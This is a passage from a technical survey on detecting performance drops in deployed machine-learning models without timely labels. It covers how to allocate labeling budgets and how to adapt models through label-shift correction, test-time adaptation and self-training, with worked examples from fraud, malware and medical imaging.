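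Cerqueira and colleagues compared STUDD with a model that never changes and a detector that receives every label immediately, using 19 streams. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The label shares include only the labels used for training, not the ones the fully labeled detector needs for monitoring.

| Stream | Kappa, no updates | Kappa, STUDD | Kappa, all labels | Labels used, STUDD | Labels used, all-labels detector |
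|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, abrupt drift | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 19% | 19% |
| Posture | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 4% | 6% |
| Electricity prices | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 18% | 73% |
| Poker hands | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2% | 78% |
| Bike rentals | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 6% | 35% |

Judging by the scores and label counts, STUDD never triggered retraining on seven of the 19 streams. The fully labeled detector did no better on five of these. On the other two, bike rentals and credit scoring, it reached kappas of 0.31 and 0.24, compared with 0.02 and 0.10 for STUDD. The student and teacher both use only the inputs, so pure concept drift does not affect their disagreement. This may also be why STUDD found so few drifts in the tests by Alencar and colleagues.

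### Tracking estimated errors

The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas controls false alarms under continuous checking, but it needs labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors in that test with estimated ones. The method still needs labeled cases that the deployed model did not train on.

1. The operator uses some of these cases to train an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the inputs how large the deployed model's error will be.
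2. On the remaining labeled cases, the operator chooses one cutoff for a high true error and another for a high estimated error. Cases above the second cutoff count as flagged. The cutoffs should flag as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below a limit, which was 20% of all flags in the experiments.
3. After launch, the operator tracks the share of flagged cases. The test raises an alarm when this share exceeds its level in the labeled data by more than a tolerance and a margin for sampling error.

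The error estimator only has to rank cases roughly by error. In experiments on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags covered 40% to 90% of the high-error cases.

The four datasets cover California house prices, bike rentals, home-equity loans and a health survey. Amoukou and colleagues removed part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases with a high value of one feature, and then gradually reintroduced such cases after launch. Over about 7,300 simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracks the average estimated error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. A shift counted as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The figures therefore measure how well estimated errors replace true ones, which isn't quite the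 same as measuring how many real drops in performance the method detects.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, judging it against the models' actual error. They trained a separate model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

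The guarantee against false alarms holds if false flags don't become more common after launch. There is no similar guarantee against missed shifts. When concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, the true errors rise while the estimated errors stay the same.

The method also needs enough past errors to learn from. The bank has 245,000 payments with final labels, about 245 of them fraudulent. If the model misses 20% of those frauds, only about 49 missed frauds are available both to train the error estimator and to set the cutoffs.

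### Reversing the burden of proof

Most monitoring tests assume that a model is fine until the data show otherwise, so they raise no alarm when data are scarce. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy on the new data is more than a margin m below accuracy on a labeled test set. The filter returns "suitable" only if the evidence against this assumption is strong enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

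To apply the filter, the operator first trains a logistic regression on separate labeled cases to predict whether the model is right. The regression's inputs include the model's highest class probability and how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The operator then averages the predicted chance that the model is right, once over the test set and once over the new cases. Finally, they compare the two averages with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one.

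Pouget and colleagues ran 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and images of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%.

Like CBPE, the filter needs calibrated estimates on the new data, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee calibration without assumptions about how the data will change. They suggest regular quality checks and an adjusted margin. The court ruling lowers the insurer's accuracy from 95% to 91% without changing the inputs, so a filter with a three-point margin would still return "suitable", given enough data. More unlabeled cases would make this wrong answer look more certain.

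### When the estimator assumes the wrong change

If recorded activity falls at a music streaming service, customers may be listening less, or the data pipeline may have failed. Leest and colleagues used this example to test what happens when an estimator assumes the wrong cause. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave. They simulated a change in behavior by adding inactive users. To simulate a data fault, they set recorded activity to zero for a random half of users, as a failed join between two database tables could do.

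They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs new cases with old labeled ones and assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
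| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting is very accurate when users' behavior really changes. After a failed join, it wrongly treats many users who are still listening and unlikely to leave like the truly inactive users in the old data, because their activity wasn't recorded. When behavior changes and a join fails at the same time, assuming that F1 hasn't changed is more accurate than using either estimator.

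Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on old labeled data. If the join fails for half of users, the operator blanks the same features in half of the old cases, runs the model on the result, and then reweights the cases using only features that the fault did not affect. On the subscription data with missing values, this method estimated F1 with an average error of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting, 11.2 for assuming no change and 15.7 for optimal transport. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change was more accurate, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for this method. The main tests assume that the operator has correctly identified every fault, which is optimistic.

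In a simulated 12-week deployment with labels arriving 37 days late, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. In week 6, the join failed for many users, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model.

Estimates based on a model's confidence can be just as inaccurate. Zang and colleagues trained eight radar detectors, each on one recording of the sea, and tested each on 70 other recordings with different wave conditions. The table shows the gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. The averages weight each range of true error rates equally, so recordings on which a detector did very badly count fully.

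| Estimator | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance weighting by score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| ATC, using the highest class probability | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Probabilistic optimal transport (POT) | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| POT with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average confidence and ATC underestimated the error rate most when it was high, because the detectors' confidence stayed high even when they made many mistakes. Zang and colleagues' method, POT, compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. Suppose half of the training cases were targets, and the detector now labels only 10% of cases as targets, with full confidence. Average confidence gives an error rate of zero, while POT gives 40%. If half of the cases are still targets, at least 40% of the predictions must be wrong.

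POT works only if the class proportions stay the same. If card fraud triples and the bank's model correctly flags the additional fraud, POT will count the extra flags as errors. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of targets mistaken for waves and waves mistaken for targets. Its low errors on radar data are therefore weak evidence that it would work for fraud, where class proportions often change.

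### Acting on an alarm or on its absence

An alarm raised without labels is a good reason to check the data pipeline first, since repairing a failed join requires no labels. If the pipeline is working, the operator can have a random sample of recent cases labeled. In the earlier example, about 250 labels were enough to test for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

When true labels can't come sooner, as with loans, the operator can send doubtful cases to human reviewers or reduce the amounts the model may approve on its own. An AI judge may be faster than a person, but it also makes errors. An alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain, because it doesn't show that the model has become worse, and the available labels may all predate the change.

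The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that performance has fallen, and the monitor detects 48% of harmful shifts, as in the census test. Even if the monitor never raises false alarms, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance only to about 5.5%. For concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, it doesn't lower the chance at all. Labeling a small random sample regularly is therefore worthwhile, even when no monitor raises an alarm.

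Operators can also check their estimators against labels that arrive later. The bank could compare its June estimate of recall with the true figure in late October, once the 120-day window has closed for every June payment. If the two have matched for several months, the estimator is probably reliable under the kinds of change seen in those months. It may still fail the first time fraudsters change their methods without changing what their payments look like.

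## Choosing which cases to label

An operator with a label budget wants both to measure the model's performance and to improve it, which requires labeling different cases. Measuring performance requires a sample in which every case had a known chance of selection. The most useful cases for training are usually those the model is likely to get wrong or those that differ from its earlier training data. Performance measured only on difficult cases will look worse than it is. If the operator samples at random instead, most of the labels go to cases the model already handles well.

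### Correcting a biased sample

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions a day and is 90% accurate. It is uncertain about 200 of them and gets 60% of those right. On the other 800, it is right 97.5% of the time. An operator who labels only the uncertain cases will measure an accuracy of about 60%, however many they label.

Inverse-probability weighting can correct such a bias if the operator picks cases by lottery and records each case's chance of selection, qᵢ. Each labeled case then counts 1/qᵢ times:

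estimated accuracy = Σ (cᵢ / qᵢ) / Σ (1 / qᵢ).

Both sums run over the labeled cases, and cᵢ is 1 if the model was right about case i and 0 if it was wrong. In the table below, the operator labels 60 of the uncertain cases and 40 of the confident ones.

| Group | Cases | Labeled | q | Weight (1/q) | Correct among labeled | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 36 | 120 |
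| Confident | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 20 | 39 | 780 |

The model is right on 75 of the 100 labeled cases, so the unweighted accuracy is 75%. The weighted accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

Correcting for how cases were selected for labeling works under any kind of drift because the operator set the selection probabilities. Importance weighting, which estimates performance from old labeled cases, uses a similar formula, but the operator has to estimate the weights and assume covariate shift.

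Weighting labels by the inverse of their selection probability requires every case to have some chance of selection. If only the 200 uncertain cases can be selected, their labels contain no information about the other 800, and weighting can't make up for the missing labels. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If confident cases have a 1% chance of selection, each labeled mistake among them counts as 100 mistakes and moves the day's estimate by about ten percentage points.

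### Splitting 100 labels a day

A simpler approach is to divide the labels between random and targeted cases. Suppose the operator can get 100 labels a day and uses 30 on random cases and 70 on targeted ones. For comparison, *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts a malware analyst's capacity at about 80 files a day.

The random part yields 900 labels in a 30-day month. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900), or one point, so the estimate is within about two points of the true accuracy 95% of the time. The margin is about 11 points after one day and about four after a week.

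Using all 100 daily labels on random cases would narrow the monthly margin to 1.1 points and speed up detection. Confirming a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 random labels, which the operator collects in two and a half days at 100 a day, compared with just over eight days at 30 a day.

The targeted labels can also improve measurement. If the operator picks the 70 at random from the uncertain cases and weights all 3,000 labels from the month, the margin falls to about one point in this example. That is as good as a fully random sample, because the extra labels go to the group where the model's accuracy is hardest to estimate. If the model were 90% accurate in both groups, the margin would be about 1.8 points, hardly better than with the random labels alone.

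The operator can also train the model on labels from randomly chosen cases, as long as the operator scores the prediction the model made before training on each case. The same labels provide a fair way to choose between several updated versions of the model.

Rare events need a different split. For the bank in the running example, 900 random payments would contain about one fraud, too few to measure recall. The bank would do better to sample high-scoring payments more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. It would still need some labels for low-scoring payments, since most of the frauds the model misses are among them.

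### Rules for targeting labels

Targeting rules give each new case a score and request its label if the score crosses a threshold. They are useful only if someone can supply the label fairly quickly. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020), for example, assumes that a label is available immediately or never.

Uncertainty sampling requests labels for cases with a predicted probability near 50%. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) uses the range from 30% to 70%. With a fixed range, the number of requests varies with the stream, which makes it hard to keep to a budget. A variable threshold avoids this. It typically becomes slightly stricter after each request and relaxes after each case without one, so the labels go to the least certain cases of the period.

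When labels have a price but no fixed limit, the uncertainty threshold for requesting one can depend on the price. *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (2023) uses a threshold that is higher when labels are expensive and falls as more cases arrive.

Disagreement sampling runs several models on each case and requests a label when their predictions differ. It can find confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses, but not mistakes that all the models share.

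Coverage rules look for cases unlike those the model has trained on. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, apply one to a system that sorts malware into families:

1. A neural network compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers. Its training places files from the same family close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the training files. One family can form several clusters.
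3. Each cluster gets a radius equal to the distance from its center to its farthest member.
4. If a new file lies outside the radius of its nearest cluster, the system sets it aside for further analysis.

Guldemir and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.85 on previously unseen families after the system adapts to a few labeled examples, and 0.94 after full retraining. The rule can't find concept drift inside a known cluster, because those cases still resemble the known ones.

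Random exploration selects cases to label without regard to the model's output. *Online Semi-Supervised Concept Drift Detection with Density Estimation* (2019) recommends it on the grounds that it spreads labels uniformly over the data space. This is slightly wrong, since a random sample follows the density of the stream and contains few cases from sparse regions. With 30 random labels a day, a region that holds 1% of cases gets about one label every three days. But random exploration excludes no region, and none of the other rules can guarantee that.

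### Why uncertainty sampling misses confident errors

Concept drift can make a model wrong about cases it is confident about. In the earlier example of ten predictions, drift reversed the true labels of the three highest-scoring cases. A rule that requests labels for scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would select four of the ten cases, but none of the three that changed. The model is right about two of those four both before and after the drift, so their labels would not reveal the drift.

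The rule also keeps these errors out of the training data, so retraining won't correct them. Adding random labels would, because if drift reverses the labels of 10% of cases, about three of the 30 daily random labels will come from the affected region.

High confidence is also a problem with new kinds of input. Guldemir and colleagues note that malware classifiers' probability scores tend to stay high even for families the model has never encountered. In *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that labeling in a changing stream must include exploration to find regions where the model's old rules no longer hold.

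### Selective querying with experts

Castro and colleagues provide a disagreement rule with a guarantee. Their forecaster follows a set of N experts over n rounds of yes-or-no predictions:

1. Every expert starts with the same weight. In each round, A is the weighted share of experts that predict "yes", and the forecaster predicts "yes" with probability A.
2. It requests the label with probability q = min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1), where η is the learning rate.
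3. If it gets the label, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η/q).

Dividing by q in the last step is inverse-probability weighting.

With ten experts and a million rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.0043. At that rate, the forecaster always requests a label when the weighted vote is evenly split. It requests a label 36% of the time when 90% of the weight is on one side, and about 4% of the time when 99% is. When the experts are unanimous, it requests a label in about one round in 700.

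The expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + nη/8,

or about 1,070 extra mistakes in this example. The bound is the same as with full labels, and drift doesn't invalidate it. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the forecaster made slightly more mistakes than one with every label, but it used far fewer labels. The simulated data came from a fixed distribution, so these results don't show how many labels the rule would save under drift.

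The guarantee covers only the choice between experts. Suppose concept drift makes ten versions of a fraud model wrong about the same payments. The versions still agree, so the forecaster requests labels for only about one in 700 of those payments. An operator using this rule would therefore need a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

### Malware detection with 50 to 250 labels a month

Amalapuram and colleagues tested their method, SEED, on one collection of Windows programs (BODMAS) and two of Android apps (AndroZoo and APIGraph). The detector first trained on several months of data in which a random 20% of files had labels. In each later month, an analyst labeled a fixed number of new files, and the detector trained on those.

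The table shows how well the detector found malware in the later months. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over time, where 1 is perfect. The last row is for A-GEM, a different learning method that received every label throughout.

| Labels per month | BODMAS | AndroZoo | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 150 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.934 |
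| 200 | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.938 |
| 250 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.944 |
| All (A-GEM) | 0.670 | 0.938 | 0.965 |

More labels helped steadily on APIGraph, and on AndroZoo up to 200 labels a month. BODMAS showed no clear trend, and its standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.057. AndroZoo has about 2,800 apps a month, so even the smallest budget covers almost 2% of them.

The last row is only a rough guide to how much missing labels reduce performance, because A-GEM and SEED learn in different ways. On BODMAS, A-GEM with all the labels did worse than SEED with 50 labels a month, and that difference must be due to the method.

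SEED's selection rule is nearly the opposite of a coverage rule. It computes each new file's average distance from stored benign files and from stored malware. Half of the budget goes to the files closest to the benign group and half to those closest to the malware. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried the farthest files, but most of these were benign, and training on them biased the detector. FARM doesn't have this problem because it sorts only malware. SEED's evaluation compares it at each budget with complete systems that also train differently, so the results don't show how much the selection rule contributes.

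HCL, a method that competes with SEED, depended heavily on its initial labels. With 50 labels a month on AndroZoo, it scored 0.807 when all its initial training data was labeled, but only 0.536 when 20% was. SEED scored 0.839 with 20% labeled.

Wrong labels can harm a model more than having few labels. When Amalapuram and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels on APIGraph, SEED's score fell to 0.736, below the 0.915 it reached with 50 correct labels a month. On BODMAS, the same error rate caused no visible harm. Where labels are unreliable, an operator may gain more from having a second analyst check some of them than from buying more labels.

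### Identifying devices with 33 labels a week

Random selection can also be better for training. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that recognizes 21 types of connected device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. The researchers trained it on three months of data, then ran it for two years in a laboratory network while the devices' behavior changed. At the end of each week, they labeled some of that week's traffic and retrained the classifier on all the labeled data so far.

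Labeling all of the roughly 33,000 flows (records of single connections) each week almost eliminated the degradation. The main tests capped labels at 0.1% of traffic, or about 33 a week, which is fewer than two per device type. The scores below are F1 averaged over device types and weeks. The classifier started at 0.974.

| How flows were chosen | Share labeled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the cap | 0.100% | 0.897 |
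| At random, with a rate that follows a drift signal | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| At random, with a rate that follows the number of low-confidence flows | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| At random, with a weekly rate drawn by chance | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Lowest confidence within each predicted type | 0.123% | 0.891 |

With the same number of labels, random selection beat uncertainty sampling by about 0.012, roughly three times the standard deviation between random runs. Spreading the low-confidence labels across all predicted types helped, but it took more labels and still did worse than random selection.

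Azizi and colleagues also tried a drift detector that flags a flow if any of its features is unusual for the predicted device. Labeling only the flagged flows gave an F1 of 0.917 and used 2.66% of the traffic. This approach failed, for example, on the Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker whose F1 dropped from 0.938 to 0.446 in a single week in the summer of 2022. After retraining on the flagged flows, its F1 was 0.389 the next week, because those flows covered only part of the speaker's new behavior.

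Labeling as many random flows as the detector flagged raised the average F1 to 0.965. But this comparison overstates the benefit of random selection, which used nearly four times as many labels, covering 10.15% of the traffic. When the detector learned only from the flows it flagged, it flagged fewer over time and so received fewer labels. The comparison at the 0.1% cap is fairer.

With 33 labels a week, how the model trains on them may matter as much as how the operator selects them. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that when labels are very scarce and patterns don't last, it is better to train on each label repeatedly and risk overfitting than to adapt too slowly.

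### Moving labels to periods of change

Labels seem most valuable just after a change, so an operator might save them in quiet periods. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes a schedule that raises the labeling rate when a detector finds drift, then drops it below normal before restoring it. With a normal budget of 100 labels a day, the operator could request 200 a day for ten days and 50 a day for the next 20, which keeps the monthly total at 3,000. The detector should use only labels from randomly chosen cases. If it also used labels from targeted cases, a switch to harder cases would look like a rise in the error rate.

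The device study comes closest to testing this idea. Its drift-guided rule sets each week's labeling rate in proportion to the number of flagged flows, and the rate reaches its 0.1% cap when that number is the highest so far. The rule used 17% fewer labels than labeling at the cap every week, and its F1 was 0.004 lower, a difference within the variation between runs.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the labeling rate should follow the drift, mainly because their rule beat a run with rates drawn by chance. But that run used 40% fewer labels. A constant rate of 0.083% would be a fairer comparison, but they didn't test one. Interpolating between the random runs at 0.05% and 0.1% suggests it would score about 0.891, only 0.002 below the drift-guided rule. The saving may therefore arise simply because the last few labels each week add little.

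The rule also never exceeds the cap, so the labels it saves when drift is low aren't used when drift is high. SEED's monthly budgets were fixed, so its results don't show whether a drift-guided labeling rate works better than a constant one either. An operator with a year of fully labeled records could test this by replaying them once with each labeling rate, using the same total number of labels both times.

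## Adapting without new labels

An operator without fresh labels can still change a model's predictions, but has to assume something about how the world has changed. Label shift is the easiest case, because the operator can calculate the right correction from old labels and new predictions.

### Correcting for label shift

Suppose a hospital's model flags X-rays that may show pneumonia. In the old labeled data, 10% of patients had the disease, and the model flagged 80% of them and 10% of the others, or 17% of all patients (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). This month it flags 31%.

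Under label shift, sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, so the model still flags 80% of one group and 10% of the other. If q is the new share of sick patients, then

0.31 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q),

which gives q = (0.31 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.30. The share of sick patients has risen from 10% to 30%.

Label shift changes only the class ratio in Bayes' rule, so the operator can now correct each score by multiplying the patient's odds of pneumonia by (0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90), or about 3.9. A score of 0.30 becomes 0.62. Flagging corrected scores above 0.5 is the same as lowering the threshold on the old scores to about 0.21.

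*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of classes. The method uses old labeled cases to build a confusion matrix C, which records the share of each true class that the model assigns to each predicted class. The predicted class shares in the new data equal C times the true class shares, so multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of C recovers the true ones. The method assumes label shift, and C has an inverse only if the old data include examples of every class and the model can distinguish the classes. Epidemiologists had used the same idea since the 1960s.

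The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a weak one gives noisy estimates because the formula divides by the difference between the two flagging rates. With 1,000 new patients, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the model flagged 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the standard error would be about 16 points.

An older alternative uses the scores themselves. The operator corrects every score using the old class shares, averages the corrected scores to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that this method needs calibrated scores, which modern neural networks usually don't produce. They found it very competitive after calibration. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label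 shift quantification*, proves that the method also tolerates a few cases that belong to none of the known classes, and that the number of such cases limits the harm they do, however strange they look.

### When the same correction does harm

Now suppose that 10% of patients still have pneumonia, but a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier. The model still flags 80% of sick patients, but it now flags about 25.6% of healthy ones. It again flags 31% of all patients (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.256 × 0.9).

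The formula again gives 30%, and the operator again multiplies the odds by 3.9. This lowers the threshold when the model is already raising too many false alarms, so the model raises even more.

The flagging rate can't show whether the label shift assumption is wrong, because any rate between 10% and 80% is consistent with some share of sick patients. The full distribution of scores is a better check, because under label shift it must be a mixture of the old distributions for sick and healthy patients. If no mixture fits, the assumption is wrong, but other kinds of shift can also produce scores that fit.

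An operator can settle the question much faster with a few labels. If the share of sick patients has tripled, 77% of flagged patients are sick, compared with only 26% if the scanner caused the change. An operator who has ten random flagged patients examined, and applies the correction only if at least six are sick, will make the right choice about 95% of the time in either case.

The correction is fragile when a class is rare. Suppose the bank's model flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine payments, and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.6%, a change hardly anyone would notice, the formula estimates fraud at 2.3 payments in 1,000, more than double the true rate.

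*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested six ways of estimating class shares under several kinds of shift. Many methods that handled label shift well did badly under other shifts, and none was robust to all of them. But *RLSbench* (2023), a large benchmark, found consistent gains from reweighting even when the inputs within each class had also changed somewhat. The two results are compatible because the correction can help on balance if the class shares have changed a lot and the classes themselves only a little. An operator without labels doesn't know whether these conditions hold.

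### Class shares that keep changing

The share of patients with flu changes every week, so a single correction soon goes out of date. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed how to update the correction after every case without new labels.

In the hospital example, each flagged patient gives an estimate of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.29, for the share of sick patients, and each unflagged one gives (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or −0.14. Neither number is a possible share, but if 31% of patients are flagged, the average over all patients is 0.30. The same method gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate under any reweighting of the classes, so the operator can use ordinary online learning algorithms without the labels they normally need.

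The simplest algorithm averages all the estimates so far, another averages only those in a recent window, and a third adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using a stream that switched between mostly dogs and mostly cats every 1,000 images.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.6% |
| Best fixed reweighting, chosen in hindsight | 10.2% |
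| Average of all past estimates | 10.3% |
| Window of 100 images | 8.9% |
| Window of 1,000 images | 11.2% |
| Gradient descent | 10.2% |

The short window did best here, but it did worse than the unchanged model when the switches came every 100 images. It also raised the error rate on a real stream of computer-science abstracts from 27.2% to 30.1%, while gradient descent lowered it to 25.5%. Without labels, the operator cannot easily tell which window is right.

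Wu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the average error of gradient descent exceeds that of the best fixed reweighting by at most order 1/√T. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that the proof assumes the loss is convex in the weights, which rarely holds. They also argue that a fixed reweighting is a poor benchmark when the class shares keep changing.

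Bai and colleagues instead compare their method with the best model for each round. The method estimates the current class shares, weights the old labeled data to match them, and updates the model on the result. Like the algorithm of Wan and colleagues, it runs several copies with different learning rates. Its total regret is of order

V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where V is the sum of all changes in the class shares from one round to the next. The average regret per round is therefore of order (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the speed of change. The same cube root appeared in the earlier calculation of the best window length, and for the same reason. If the shares keep changing at the same speed, the average regret doesn't shrink, however long the model runs.

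*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg et al., 2023) reaches the same rate without requiring a convex loss. Its method keeps the model fixed, forecasts the class shares separately and uses those forecasts to reweight the model's scores. This works with any model that outputs probabilities, including decision trees. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

On CIFAR-10 images whose class shares switched at random, the method lowered the error rate from 16% to 10%. Knowing the true shares would have lowered it to 5.4%, so the method achieved a little over half of the possible reduction. On computer-science abstracts, it achieved only about a quarter.

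The guarantees assume a known confusion matrix, but the operator has to estimate it from N old labeled cases. This adds an error of order 1/√N that the guarantees omit and that new unlabeled data cannot remove.

*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (Wu, Datta and colleagues, 2024) also updates the part of a neural network that extracts features from images. The method rotates new images and trains the network to recognize the rotation, which requires no labels. After each update, it refits the final layer on the old labeled data so that the class correction still works. Adding these updates to Baby and colleagues' method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.0% to 7.5%. Updating after every batch of ten images lowered it only to 11.2%, because such small batches are too noisy. Updating every 100 batches worked best.

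*Fed-ADE* (2026) proves a regret bound of the same order for systems where many clients each adapt to their own data. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies the score-averaging method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without retraining. All of these methods assume some form of label shift, so none would protect the hospital from the new scanner's effect on healthy lungs.

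### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation is designed for changes in the inputs, such as fog, blur or a new camera. It changes a deployed model using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a widely copied version for neural networks. It has four steps:

1. For each new batch, the network's normalization layers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every internal feature. They use these instead of the values from training to rescale the feature, as (x − μ)/σ.
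2. Each layer then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β, and the network makes its predictions.
3. The algorithm computes the average entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model is unsure. For two classes, a 70/30 prediction has an entropy of 0.61 and a 90/10 prediction 0.33.
4. It adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch on.

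The first step undoes simple distortions. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so a value of 12 was normalized to +1. If a new camera adds 4 to every value, the same object gives 16, which is normalized to +3 with the old statistics. The new batch has a mean of 14, so 16 is normalized to +1 with the updated statistics.

The last two steps assume that confident predictions are usually right, so that making the model more confident also makes it more accurate. Wang and colleagues limit the damage if the assumption is wrong by adjusting only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

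On heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, the unchanged model had an error rate of 40.8%. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, and the full method reduced it to 14.3%. Recomputing the statistics accounted for almost nine-tenths of the gain.

The method failed when the original model was too inaccurate. A model trained on handwritten digits was wrong on 71.3% of house numbers in street photos, and adaptation raised the error rate to 79.8%. Making predictions more confident is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong.

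New normalization statistics can also do harm on their own if a batch contains mostly one class. Suppose a feature is 2 for dogs and 0 for cats. In an even mix the mean is 1, so centering puts dogs at +1 and cats at −1. In a batch of only dogs the mean is 2, so centering puts every dog at 0, halfway between the two classes, and the feature no longer identifies them as dogs.

Many later methods try to avoid learning from bad predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the model only on cases whose prediction entropy is below a threshold. It does this because adapting on high-entropy cases can hurt performance, a finding reported in another survey, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). Filtering by entropy doesn't remove confident errors, so it doesn't help with concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

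### Self-training on pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used in training as if it were a true label. In self-training, the model predicts new cases, the operator keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold, and the model trains on them. Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 15.7% with this method on the distorted CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than with entropy minimization.

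Self-training works best when the data changes gradually. For example, suppose class A has values from 0 to 3 and class B has values from 7 to 10. The model puts its boundary at 5, midway between them. Each month, all values rise by 1.

In the first month, class A covers 1 to 4 and class B covers 8 to 11. The old boundary still separates them, so every pseudo-label is right, and retraining moves the boundary to 6. The same happens every month. After six months, A covers 6 to 9, B covers 13 to 16, and the boundary is at 11. The model still classifies every case correctly, although all of class A is now above the original boundary.

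If the values rise by 6 all at once, the model's boundary is still at 5, so it labels every case B. After retraining on these labels, it predicts only B. A confidence filter would not prevent this, because many of the mislabeled cases are far from the boundary.

After a jump of 4, the model's errors reinforce themselves. Class A now covers 4 to 7, but the model labels everything above 5 as B, including two-thirds of A. Retraining on these pseudo-labels can't correct the errors, because the labels change from A to B exactly at the old boundary, so the boundary stays there. If the values then rise by 1 more, all of A is above the boundary and the model labels everything as B. With true labels, the model would have recovered after the first jump.

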